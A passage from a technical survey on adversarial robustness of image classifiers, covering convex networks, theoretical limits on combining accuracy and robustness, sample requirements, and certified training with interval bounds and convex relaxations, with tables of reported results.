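
| Task | Feature-convex | Gaussian smoothing | α,β-CROWN |
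|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0016 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Malimg | 0.0030 | 112 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0018 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0018 | 5.8 | 9.1 |

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that bounds a network's output and splits hard cases into easier ones. To keep its running time manageable, Pfrommer and colleagues gave it a network with only one hidden layer of 200 units. Smoothing, on the other hand, used a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, while the feature-convex network had five convolutional layers. With such different networks, the comparison doesn't isolate how much accuracy convexity costs.

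### Several convex outputs allow non-convex regions

Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, report much better accuracy from convex networks. Their results on all ten CIFAR-10 classes were:

| Network | Unrestricted: training | Unrestricted: test | Convex: training | Convex: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 99.2% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 69.9% |
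| Convolutional | 99.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.5% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 91.1% |

Convexity raised the fully connected network's test accuracy by 6 points and lowered the other two networks' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 8 points and the losses were 4 and 7. In every case, the convex network had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy. When Sivaprasad and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the unrestricted fully connected network memorised them all, while the convex one did no better than chance even on the training images.

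However, these networks compute one convex score per class and predict the class with the largest score. The boundary between two classes is where the difference of their scores is zero, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Sivaprasad and colleagues point this out themselves and give a small two-class example in which neither region is convex.

Any score that a ReLU network computes is the difference of two convex functions, so with enough units a second output removes the restriction. On Nakkiran's task, for example, one output can be the sum of ReLU(t + 0.5) over all entries, and the other the sum of ReLU(t − 0.5) plus n/2. Comparing the two reproduces the rounding classifier exactly. But the tangent-plane certificate no longer applies, because it requires the difference to be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest making the sensitive class's score convex and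 all the others concave, so that its difference from each of the others is convex.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10 that does involve convex regions, Sivaprasad and colleagues trained networks with a single output to tell animals from vehicles. A single convex network had almost no gap between training and test accuracy, but was less accurate than an unrestricted network, which classified 89.6% of the test images correctly. Combining several convex networks, with another network to weight their predictions for each image, brought the accuracy closer to 89.6%, but the combination can have non-convex regions. These results show that convex networks can generalise well, but not how robust they are, because all the accuracies were measured on unaltered images.

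### Why these networks are hard to train

How well a network trains with non-negative weights depends heavily on its design. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested three fully connected designs on CIFAR-10, all with convex outputs. The plain ReLU version reached a test accuracy of 27.4%. Connecting the input directly to every layer, as Amos and colleagues do, raised this to 53.1%. Sivaprasad and colleagues' own version reached 69.9%, using an activation function that lets negative values through, a wider first layer and rescaled inputs.

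The usual way to keep weights non-negative is to set any negative weight to zero after each update. According to *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026), this can slow training because it undoes part of the update. *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025) instead attributes slow training to the starting weights. Standard methods draw these from a distribution with mean zero, which is impossible if none may be negative. The paper reports that, in its power-system application, networks with starting values designed for non-negative weights had similar accuracy to ordinary networks.

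Another approach computes each weight as log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive, and trains u without restriction. Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, shows that a weight can then get stuck, because the function's slope is tiny when u is well below zero and updates barely change the weight. To keep the weight moving, Siahkoohi adds to u the output of a second network that reads the current batch of training examples.

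Siahkoohi tested this remedy on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network of Sivaprasad and colleagues, with five runs per method. The remedy had the highest median test accuracy of four methods, and in four of the five runs it beat Sivaprasad and colleagues' rule for handling negative weights. But its training and validation curves overlapped with those of the two standard methods, so it hardly changed how well the network fitted the data. The network had ten outputs, and the experiment did not address the cats-and-dogs problem, which still seems to be open.

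*Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* suggests checking whether convexity is too restrictive by training a small unrestricted network, a convex one, and a convex one on the negated target, then comparing the better convex network with the unrestricted one. A small gap in performance suggests that convexity is not too restrictive, but a large gap is harder to interpret because poor training can also cause one, as it did on the training images of cats and dogs.

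### Making the training problem convex instead

For networks with one hidden layer, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi use a convex program that avoids the difficulty of training and does not restrict the decision regions. For each pattern of activity, the program requires v·x to be at least 0 on the training inputs x where a hidden unit with weights v should be active, and at most 0 on the rest. These conditions are linear in v.

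The program includes two weight vectors for each pattern, one that adds to the score and one that subtracts from it. Because units can subtract, the resulting network can compute ReLU(t + 0.5) − ReLU(t − 0.5), and both classes can have non-convex regions. It has no tangent-plane certificate because its score need not be convex in the input.

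## Whether the data allow accuracy and robustness together

A more flexible network can recover accuracy lost because the model class is too restricted, but not accuracy lost because of the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier, however flexible, misclassifies most inputs under attack. Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble that distribution.

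### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features equals ηy plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

The first feature is robust but does not always match the label. Its value is 1 or −1, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius below 1 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this sign has standard and robust accuracies of 95% each.

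A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right Φ(3) = 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Each feature then has the distribution it would have if the label were −y, so the classifier that averages them is wrong 99.87% of the time.

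Nakkiran's majority task also has thousands of weak features, but each is 1 or −1, so rounding them removes the attack. No filter can remove the attack here, because the shifted features look exactly like unaltered features from the other class.

### A limit on every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and any ℓ∞ radius of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error

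With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Counting inputs shows where the 19 comes from. Among 10,000 typical inputs, the first feature is right on 9,500 and wrong on 500. On those 500, the weak features indicate the opposite class from the first feature. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so even if all of them fall among these 500 inputs, it still follows the weak features on the other 400, or 80%.

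Now the attacker reverses the weak features of every input. The 9,500 inputs become indistinguishable from conflicting inputs of the opposite class, so the classifier again follows the weak features 80% of the time, but they are now wrong. It therefore classifies at most 20% of these inputs, or 1,900, correctly. It misclassifies the other 500 because all their features now point to the wrong class. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%, and it would be lower if some of the 100 errors were among the 9,500 inputs.

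This count does not depend on the form of the classifier, so extra capacity cannot help. The theorem covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones.

The theorem also implies that the best possible robust accuracy is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves. Robust accuracy above 95% would require standard accuracy below 95%, which is impossible because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. The most accurate classifier combines all the features and is right 99.95% of the time. With these data, the most robust classifier is therefore about 5 points less accurate, and restricting the classifier to be linear does not widen the gap.

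Robust training finds this solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, a support vector machine has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives an accuracy of p on both measures.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) base their evidence that real data behave similarly on linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy but made it less robust. This fits the theory, but a non-linear classifier might not face the same trade-off. In the conference version of the paper, they write that the loss of accuracy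 is inevitable in practice, but in the other version they write only that it may be.

### Distances between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image datasets allow both accuracy and robustness. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes).

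| Dataset | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few training images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual radius, so balls of that radius around images from different classes do not overlap.

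If all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a simple classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at any radius below r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the input within r of its own class and more than r from every other. With the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, an image perturbed by 0.031 would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. The classifier is also smooth, because moving the input changes each distance it compares by no more than the length of the move.

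This proof does not show that an ordinary network can compute such a classifier. Yang and colleagues therefore trained networks with access to the test images and attacked them at the usual radii:

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

Suitable weights therefore exist for these images, at least judging by the attack used. But the networks had been trained on the test images, so the experiment doesn't show that training could find such weights from the training images alone. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in the usual way, it classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and 93.5% under attack. On the test images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. Ordinary training gave 93.8% on unaltered test images and 0% under attack.

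### Why separated samples are not enough

The classifier in the proof uses the distance to the set of all possible images of each class, but a learner has only the training images. A new photograph of a cat is at distance zero from the set of all possible cat photographs, yet it may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Choosing the class of the nearest training image can therefore give the wrong answer even when the classes are well separated.

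Separation in a finite sample is also weak evidence about the whole distribution. The data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between inputs with different labels would be about 4, because any two inputs almost certainly differ greatly in at least one noisy feature. Two balls of radius 0.06 overlap only if their centres are within 0.12 of each other, so a flexible classifier could label all 50,000 inputs correctly and robustly, even though the theorem rules this out on new inputs.

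Yang and colleagues respond to the theorem by arguing that its classes are not truly separated, because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, whereas image classes are separated. But measuring a finite sample cannot establish this difference. They acknowledge that the distances they measured guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution only if the samples represent all possible images. The measurements do rule out overlapping balls as the reason trained networks fail on these test images.

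In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) take human vision as evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists, as Nakkiran does. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision may therefore show that good robust classifiers exist, but not that a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy.

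### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, derive conditions on the whole distribution for ℓ2 attacks. They first prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are highly concentrated. An input is robust only if it lies at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer removes almost all of a region's volume. For example, shrinking a 100-dimensional ball from radius 1 to radius 0.9 leaves 0.003% of its volume. So if a classifier has low robust error, at least one class must have nearly all its inputs in a very small part of the region assigned to that class.

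Pal and colleagues require the classes to be separated as well as concentrated, because all the classes could be concentrated in the same place. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share a of its inputs, and at most a share b of its inputs lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most a + b.

If a and b are both zero, the condition is the separation that Yang and colleagues assume. Allowing small positive values makes it more realistic, since a few photographs may be ambiguous. Checking whether photographs meet the condition would require knowing their distribution. Pal and colleagues also note that their proof gives no general algorithm for finding the classifier.

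### When the radius is small

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the radius ε is at least 2η. Morris and colleagues study what happens as ε approaches zero. Two of them had previously bounded the distance between the most robust boundary and the most accurate one by a constant times ε^(1/(d+2)). With d = 784 pixels and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, that bound is 0.99, which is almost uninformative. Their new bounds are 0.1 in general and 0.01 if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

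For smooth boundaries under ℓ2 attack, they give an intuitive argument. Moving a small piece of the boundary gains some robustly correct inputs of one class and loses some of the other. At the best position, the gain and loss are equal. The gain depends on the density of one class at distance ε on one side of the boundary, and the loss on the density of the other class at distance ε on the other side. These two densities must therefore be equal, apart from a correction for curvature.

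Densities change gradually, so the densities of the two classes differ only by order ε at the boundary. The most accurate boundary is where they are equal. Since the difference between the densities changes at a steady rate, that point is at most a constant times ε away. The full proof also covers boundaries that are not smooth.

These bounds concern the position of the boundary, but the same assumptions also limit the loss of accuracy. Inputs between the two boundaries are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so giving them the less likely label lowers accuracy only slightly. For a smooth boundary in a bounded region, the width of the strip between the boundaries and the difference in density between the classes are both of order ε, so the loss of standard accuracy is of order ε². In the earlier Gaussian example with 20% positive inputs, a radius of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 2.5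 points, while a radius of 0.1 lowers it by 0.04 points.

The theorem assumes that every point in the input space has a positive density of at least one class. This excludes classes separated by empty space and the data of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the first feature takes only two values. The constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so for images with thousands of pixel values, the bound may be informative only at radii far smaller than researchers normally use.

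### How many examples robust learning needs

Even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, there may not be enough data to learn it. Prach and Lampert prove that, for any number of training examples, there are tasks with the following properties:

- Some classifier has a robust accuracy of 100%.
- A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with a standard accuracy of 100%.
- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and training sets.

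The construction resembles Nakkiran's second one. Each input is a string of 1s and −1s plus one small extra entry, which reveals the label unless an attacker erases it. Here a random function assigns the labels to the strings, and the difficulty comes from limited data rather than limited computing time.

With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 entries plus the extra one. There are about 4.2 million possible strings, so the training set contains at most 1.2% of them. The labels of the other strings are independent of the training set, so once the attacker erases the extra entry, the learner can only guess them. Its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average.

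Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data would always allow accuracy and robustness together. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ radius of r. With at least 37 × ⌈1/r⌉^d training examples, where d is the number of features and ⌈1/r⌉ is 1/r rounded up, choosing the label of the nearest training example gives an average robust accuracy of 99% at half that radius. For 784 pixels and r = 0.1, the required number of examples is 37 followed by 784 zeros. Real images have far more structure than this worst case, so experiments are needed to find how much data is enough in practice.

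### Evidence from CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert trained networks on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes. The networks had a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means their output never changes by more than the input does. They made more passes through the smaller sets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, going from 60% to 90% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images instead of 50,000. It would probably take more, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Increasing computation without adding data helped much less.

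They also looked for fragile features in the images. They split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on different subsets:

| Directions | Share of variation | Standard test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Guessing would give 10%. Directions with very little variation therefore contain a lot of information about the label, but a small perturbation can erase it. This supports the premise of Tsipras and colleagues that real images have useful but fragile features, but not their other premise, that the robust features are too unreliable to replace them. A robust classifier might combine the large-variation directions in a way that current training does not find.

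The networks had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, one fully connected network had a certified accuracy of almost 100% on the training set, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but did much worse on the test set. Prach and Lampert also designed a single architecture that reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss, so the architecture did not prevent high standard accuracy. But fitting 50,000 images does not prove that the networks could fit the whole distribution. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

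Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy without new data. Yang and colleagues combined TRADES, a robust training method that penalises changes in the output under attack, with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 they rose less, from 85.6% to 86.4% and from 46.6% to 49.0% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

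### When more data widens the gap

More data can also increase the difference between robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes under ℓ∞ attack. They use the negative of the margin as the loss and limit the size of each weight.

With this loss, training depends only on the average of yx over the training examples. Ordinary training gives each feature the largest allowed weight, with the same sign as its average. Robust training does so only if the average is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise gives the feature no weight.

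With very few examples, the averages are mostly noise, so both classifiers do poorly. With more data, the ordinary classifier improves first, because it needs only the sign of each average to be right. The robust classifier also needs the average to exceed ε, so the gap widens. If every useful feature has a true mean above ε, the gap eventually closes. For one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a weight limit of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the gap in average loss is 0.01 after one example, 0.11 after 16 and less than 0.01 after 100.

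If every mean is below ε, the gap widens with every additional example because the robust classifier gives less and less weight to features that remain useful on unaltered inputs. More data cannot help, since no classifier can do better than guessing under an attack this strong.

These results concern the average loss, not accuracy. Dropping a feature reduces the average margin but may change few predictions. Still, Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the accuracy of neural networks. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. Their experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close with more data.

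In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 grows with scale. According to Prach and Lampert, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that matching human performance with current techniques would take far more computation than training a recent large language model. Better training methods could reduce that estimate, because it depends on the methods of the time and is not a limit set by the data.

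## Non-linear networks trained with interval bounds

Adversarial training can make a flexible network hard to attack, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust. Certified training minimises a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss, so that a verifier can prove robustness for many inputs. The most successful methods compute this bound with interval arithmetic. In theory, interval bounds hardly restrict what a network can express, but training with them loses much of the standard accuracy on photographs.

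### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Under an ℓ∞ attack, each input entry starts as an interval with its own value at the centre and radius ε. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rule for a layer that computes Wz + b from intervals with centres μ and radii r:

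new centres = Wμ + b

new radii = |W|r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. It appears because each input can be at whichever end of its interval moves the output furthest. ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so applying it to the two ends of the input interval gives the two ends of the output interval.

For a linear classifier, interval bounds give a score interval with centre w·x + b and radius ε‖w‖₁, which is exactly how much the worst perturbation changes the score. With hidden layers, the intervals can be too wide because they don't account for all the units depending on the same input. They may combine one unit's lowest value with another's highest even though no single input produces both.

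The training loss uses the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other score. Suppose the correct class scores between 2 and 5 and the only other class scores between 1 and 3. The worst gap these bounds allow is 2 − 3 = −1, so the loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31. The true worst-case loss cannot be higher than this. Adversarial training, by contrast, minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because its attack may miss the worst perturbation.

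### Two ways to compute the same ramp

The rounding network for Nakkiran's majority task relies on a ramp, a function that is −1 below x = −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, and stays there. A ReLU network can compute it in at least two ways:

- Subtracting form: ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1
- Nested form: 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(2x + 1))

An attacker with radius 0.5 can move an entry of 1 anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The ramp's output is 1 throughout this range, but the interval bounds depend on the form:

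| Form | Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting | ReLU(2x + 1) | 2 to 4 |
| Subtracting | ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 to 2 |
| Subtracting | Output | −1 to 3 |
| Nested | ReLU(2x + 1) | 2 to 4 |
| Nested | 2 − ReLU(2x + 1) | −2 to 0 |
| Nested | Output | exactly 1 |

Reaching the lower bound of −1 would require x to be 0.5 in one ReLU and 1.5 in the other. The nested form contains x only once, so this conflict cannot arise.

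For an entry of −1, both forms give exactly −1. Suppose two networks, one using the subtracting form and the other the nested form, each add up 10,000 ramps, one for each entry of the majority task. They make the same prediction on every input, and both have standard and robust accuracies of 97.7%. With the subtracting form, the lower bound on the score of every positive input is −10,000, and the upper bound for a typical negative input, with 4,900 entries of 1, is 3 × 4,900 − 5,100 = 9,600. Certified accuracy is therefore practically zero. With the nested form, every bound is exact and certified accuracy is 97.7%.

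Whether interval bounds can certify a function thus depends on how the network computes it, and in this case the network can be certified without losing accuracy.

### What interval-certified networks can express

The same is possible for far more functions than the ramp. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any positive tolerance, some network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set.

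In the CIFAR-10 sample that Yang and colleagues measured, an image perturbed by 8/255 is still at least 0.15 closer to its own class than to any other. The distance to each class is a continuous function, so by the theorem some network computes all ten distances with interval bounds that are off by at most 0.07. This is accurate enough to certify every image in the sample. Requiring a network to be certifiable with interval bounds therefore does not reduce accuracy on this sample, provided the network can be as large as necessary. The theorem does not show that a network of practical size would be enough, or that training would find one that works on new images.

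However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true claim about robustness that interval bounds cannot prove. Suppose the points are −2, 0 and 2, with labels −, + and −. A perfect classifier is robust at every radius below 1. For any one of these radii, Baader and colleagues' theorem provides a network that interval bounds can certify at that radius, but no single network can be certified at all of them.

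As the radius approaches 1, the bounds must become exact at −1 and 1 for every hidden unit that matters. At the first layer, this would require a linear function of x that is higher in the middle interval than in both outer ones, or lower than in both, which is impossible. The limit is stricter for networks with only one hidden layer. For any radius below half the distance between the points, there are finite sets of points for which interval bounds cannot certify any such network.

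Both results assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. The proof for real numbers also needs weights that may be too large for a computer to represent. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore proves a separate theorem for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. The theorem covers inputs between −1 and 1, all the common number formats and most activation functions in use. For any target function, even a discontinuous one, some network has interval bounds that exactly match the minimum and maximum of the rounded target on every box.

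It follows that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes exactly the same predictions and that interval bounds can prove robust. The theorem holds even for networks with no activation function, which would be linear with real numbers but are non-linear because of rounding. Like the earlier theorem, it shows only that a suitable network exists.

### Why loose bounds reduce accuracy

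Training against interval bounds penalises loose bounds as well as wrong predictions. On an entry of 1, the subtracting ramp has an interval loss of 1.31 because its lower bound is −1, although its true worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. Training therefore changes the weights of a function that is already correct and robust. The nested form would remove the penalty, but no small change to the weights turns the subtracting form into the nested one. Shrinking the weights is an easier way to narrow the intervals.

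Training with interval bounds acts as regularisation, pushing the network towards simpler functions as the penalty in a support vector machine does. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes this regularisation as severe and says that it limits the network's effective capacity. The excess width of the intervals can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

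The best recent methods reduce this pressure by mixing interval bounds with adversarial training:

- SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarial example, not to the whole perturbation ball.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss.
- AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduce, replaces the adversarial loss in this average. It trains the network to give the same outputs on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the unaltered ones.

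None of these losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A separate verifier has to check the trained network.

Reducing the weight of the interval loss can recover some of the standard accuracy lost to heavy interval training without lowering certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues lowered the weight from 5% to 0.05% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose as the weight fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

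### The paradox of certified training

Tighter bounds would be another remedy. Most convex relaxations bound each unit between two linear functions of the previous layer rather than two constants, which preserves the units' dependence on shared inputs. In the subtracting ramp, both ReLUs are active for all x from 0.5 to 1.5, so a linear relaxation replaces them with 2x + 1 and 2x − 1. The x terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 1.

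A relaxation has to approximate only at unstable units, whose input can be positive or negative within the ball. For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, a common upper bound on ReLU is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The CROWN relaxation uses zero as the lower bound when |l| is larger than u, and the input itself when u is larger.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would never lead to lower certified accuracy. The reason is simple. If the looser relaxation can certify the best network it finds, so can the tighter one. In practice they found the opposite when they trained a small convolutional network with each relaxation. The radii were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

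| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Tightness here is how much each relaxation could certify on one ordinary MNIST network as the radius grew. Interval bounds were the loosest, but training with them produced the best networks.

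Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties that make optimisation harder. One is discontinuity. For example, in the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to be trained, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 when w is zero or slightly negative. As soon as w becomes positive, CROWN switches to its other lower bound on ReLU, and the bound on the output drops to about 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds give the correct value of 1 on both sides.

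The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. If the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds change along straight line segments, while the bounds from CROWN and DeepZ change as ratios of polynomials. By a formula that Jovanović and colleagues derive, these polynomials can have degrees of up to 5.4 billion for five layers of 100 units each. This is only a worst case, but such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

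Tighter bounds still help when these properties stay the same. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which keeps the bounds continuous. Raising this amount from 0.01 to 1 lowered certified accuracy on MNIST from 85.4% to 80.0%. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and no repaired version beat interval bounds.

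### Smoothing the loss

If the tighter relaxations fail because of a rough loss, smoothing the loss should help them. Balauca and colleagues tested this by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights. They prove that the resulting loss is continuous and has no jumps, however rough the original was. Their slower method estimates the slope from 256 sampled sets of weights. The following certified accuracies are for a small three-layer network:

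| Data and radius | Intervals, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat interval bounds at every radius, as the explanation predicts. Smoothed CROWN beat ordinary interval training only at the smaller radius on each dataset. At 2/255, it also had higher standard accuracy than ordinary interval training (54.2% versus 48.1%). The smoothed runs started from adversarially trained networks, which may account for part of the gain.

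A faster version needs only two samples per step and works on larger networks. On a five-layer network at 2/255, it reached a standard accuracy of 72.6% and a certified accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 70.6% and 56.4% for MTL-IBP on the same network. The record-setting seven-layer networks are still too large for it, because calculating CROWN bounds at every training step takes so much computation.

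### Comparison with adversarial training

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with certified training under several relaxations, using the same network and data to isolate the effect of the training method. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, even the best certified method had up to 25 points lower standard accuracy than adversarial training and up to 15 points lower accuracy under attack. On MNIST, certified training lost at most 2 points of standard accuracy and was more robust than adversarial training under ℓ∞ attack.

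These attacks may overestimate the robustness of the adversarially trained networks, but one experiment avoids this problem because the worst perturbation can be found exactly, by searching along each direction the attacker can use. The two classes were spheres in ten dimensions, one inside the other and 20 units apart, and the attacker could move an input by up to 5 along a fixed set of perpendicular directions. Perturbed inputs from the two classes can never overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Certified training still had up to 25 points lower standard accuracy and 45 points lower robust accuracy than adversarial training with the same small network, so the drop in accuracy must come from training.

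De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the gap widens as the radius grows, as the classes get closer together, and as more of the allowed perturbations point towards the boundary. All three changes also increased the number of unstable units, where relaxations are least accurate. They could not vary the number of unstable units on its own, so its correlation with the gap may not be causal.

The paradox did not appear in every experiment. The tightest relaxation did best under ℓ2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and under ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 with radius 2/255. Interval bounds describe a box, which fits an ℓ∞ ball exactly but an ℓ2 ball poorly.

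The recent mixed methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with its teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer design, on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Training | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
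| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The zeros are estimates, because the verifier failed on all of the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. At 8/255, certified training lowered standard accuracy by 20 points. The seven-layer design can do better than 53.7% without being easier to attack, but we don't know whether it can do so with weights that a verifier can certify.

### Current results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

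Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several existing methods. The table shows some of their results alongside those for AD-CERT, all under ℓ∞ attack:

| Data and radius | Method | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
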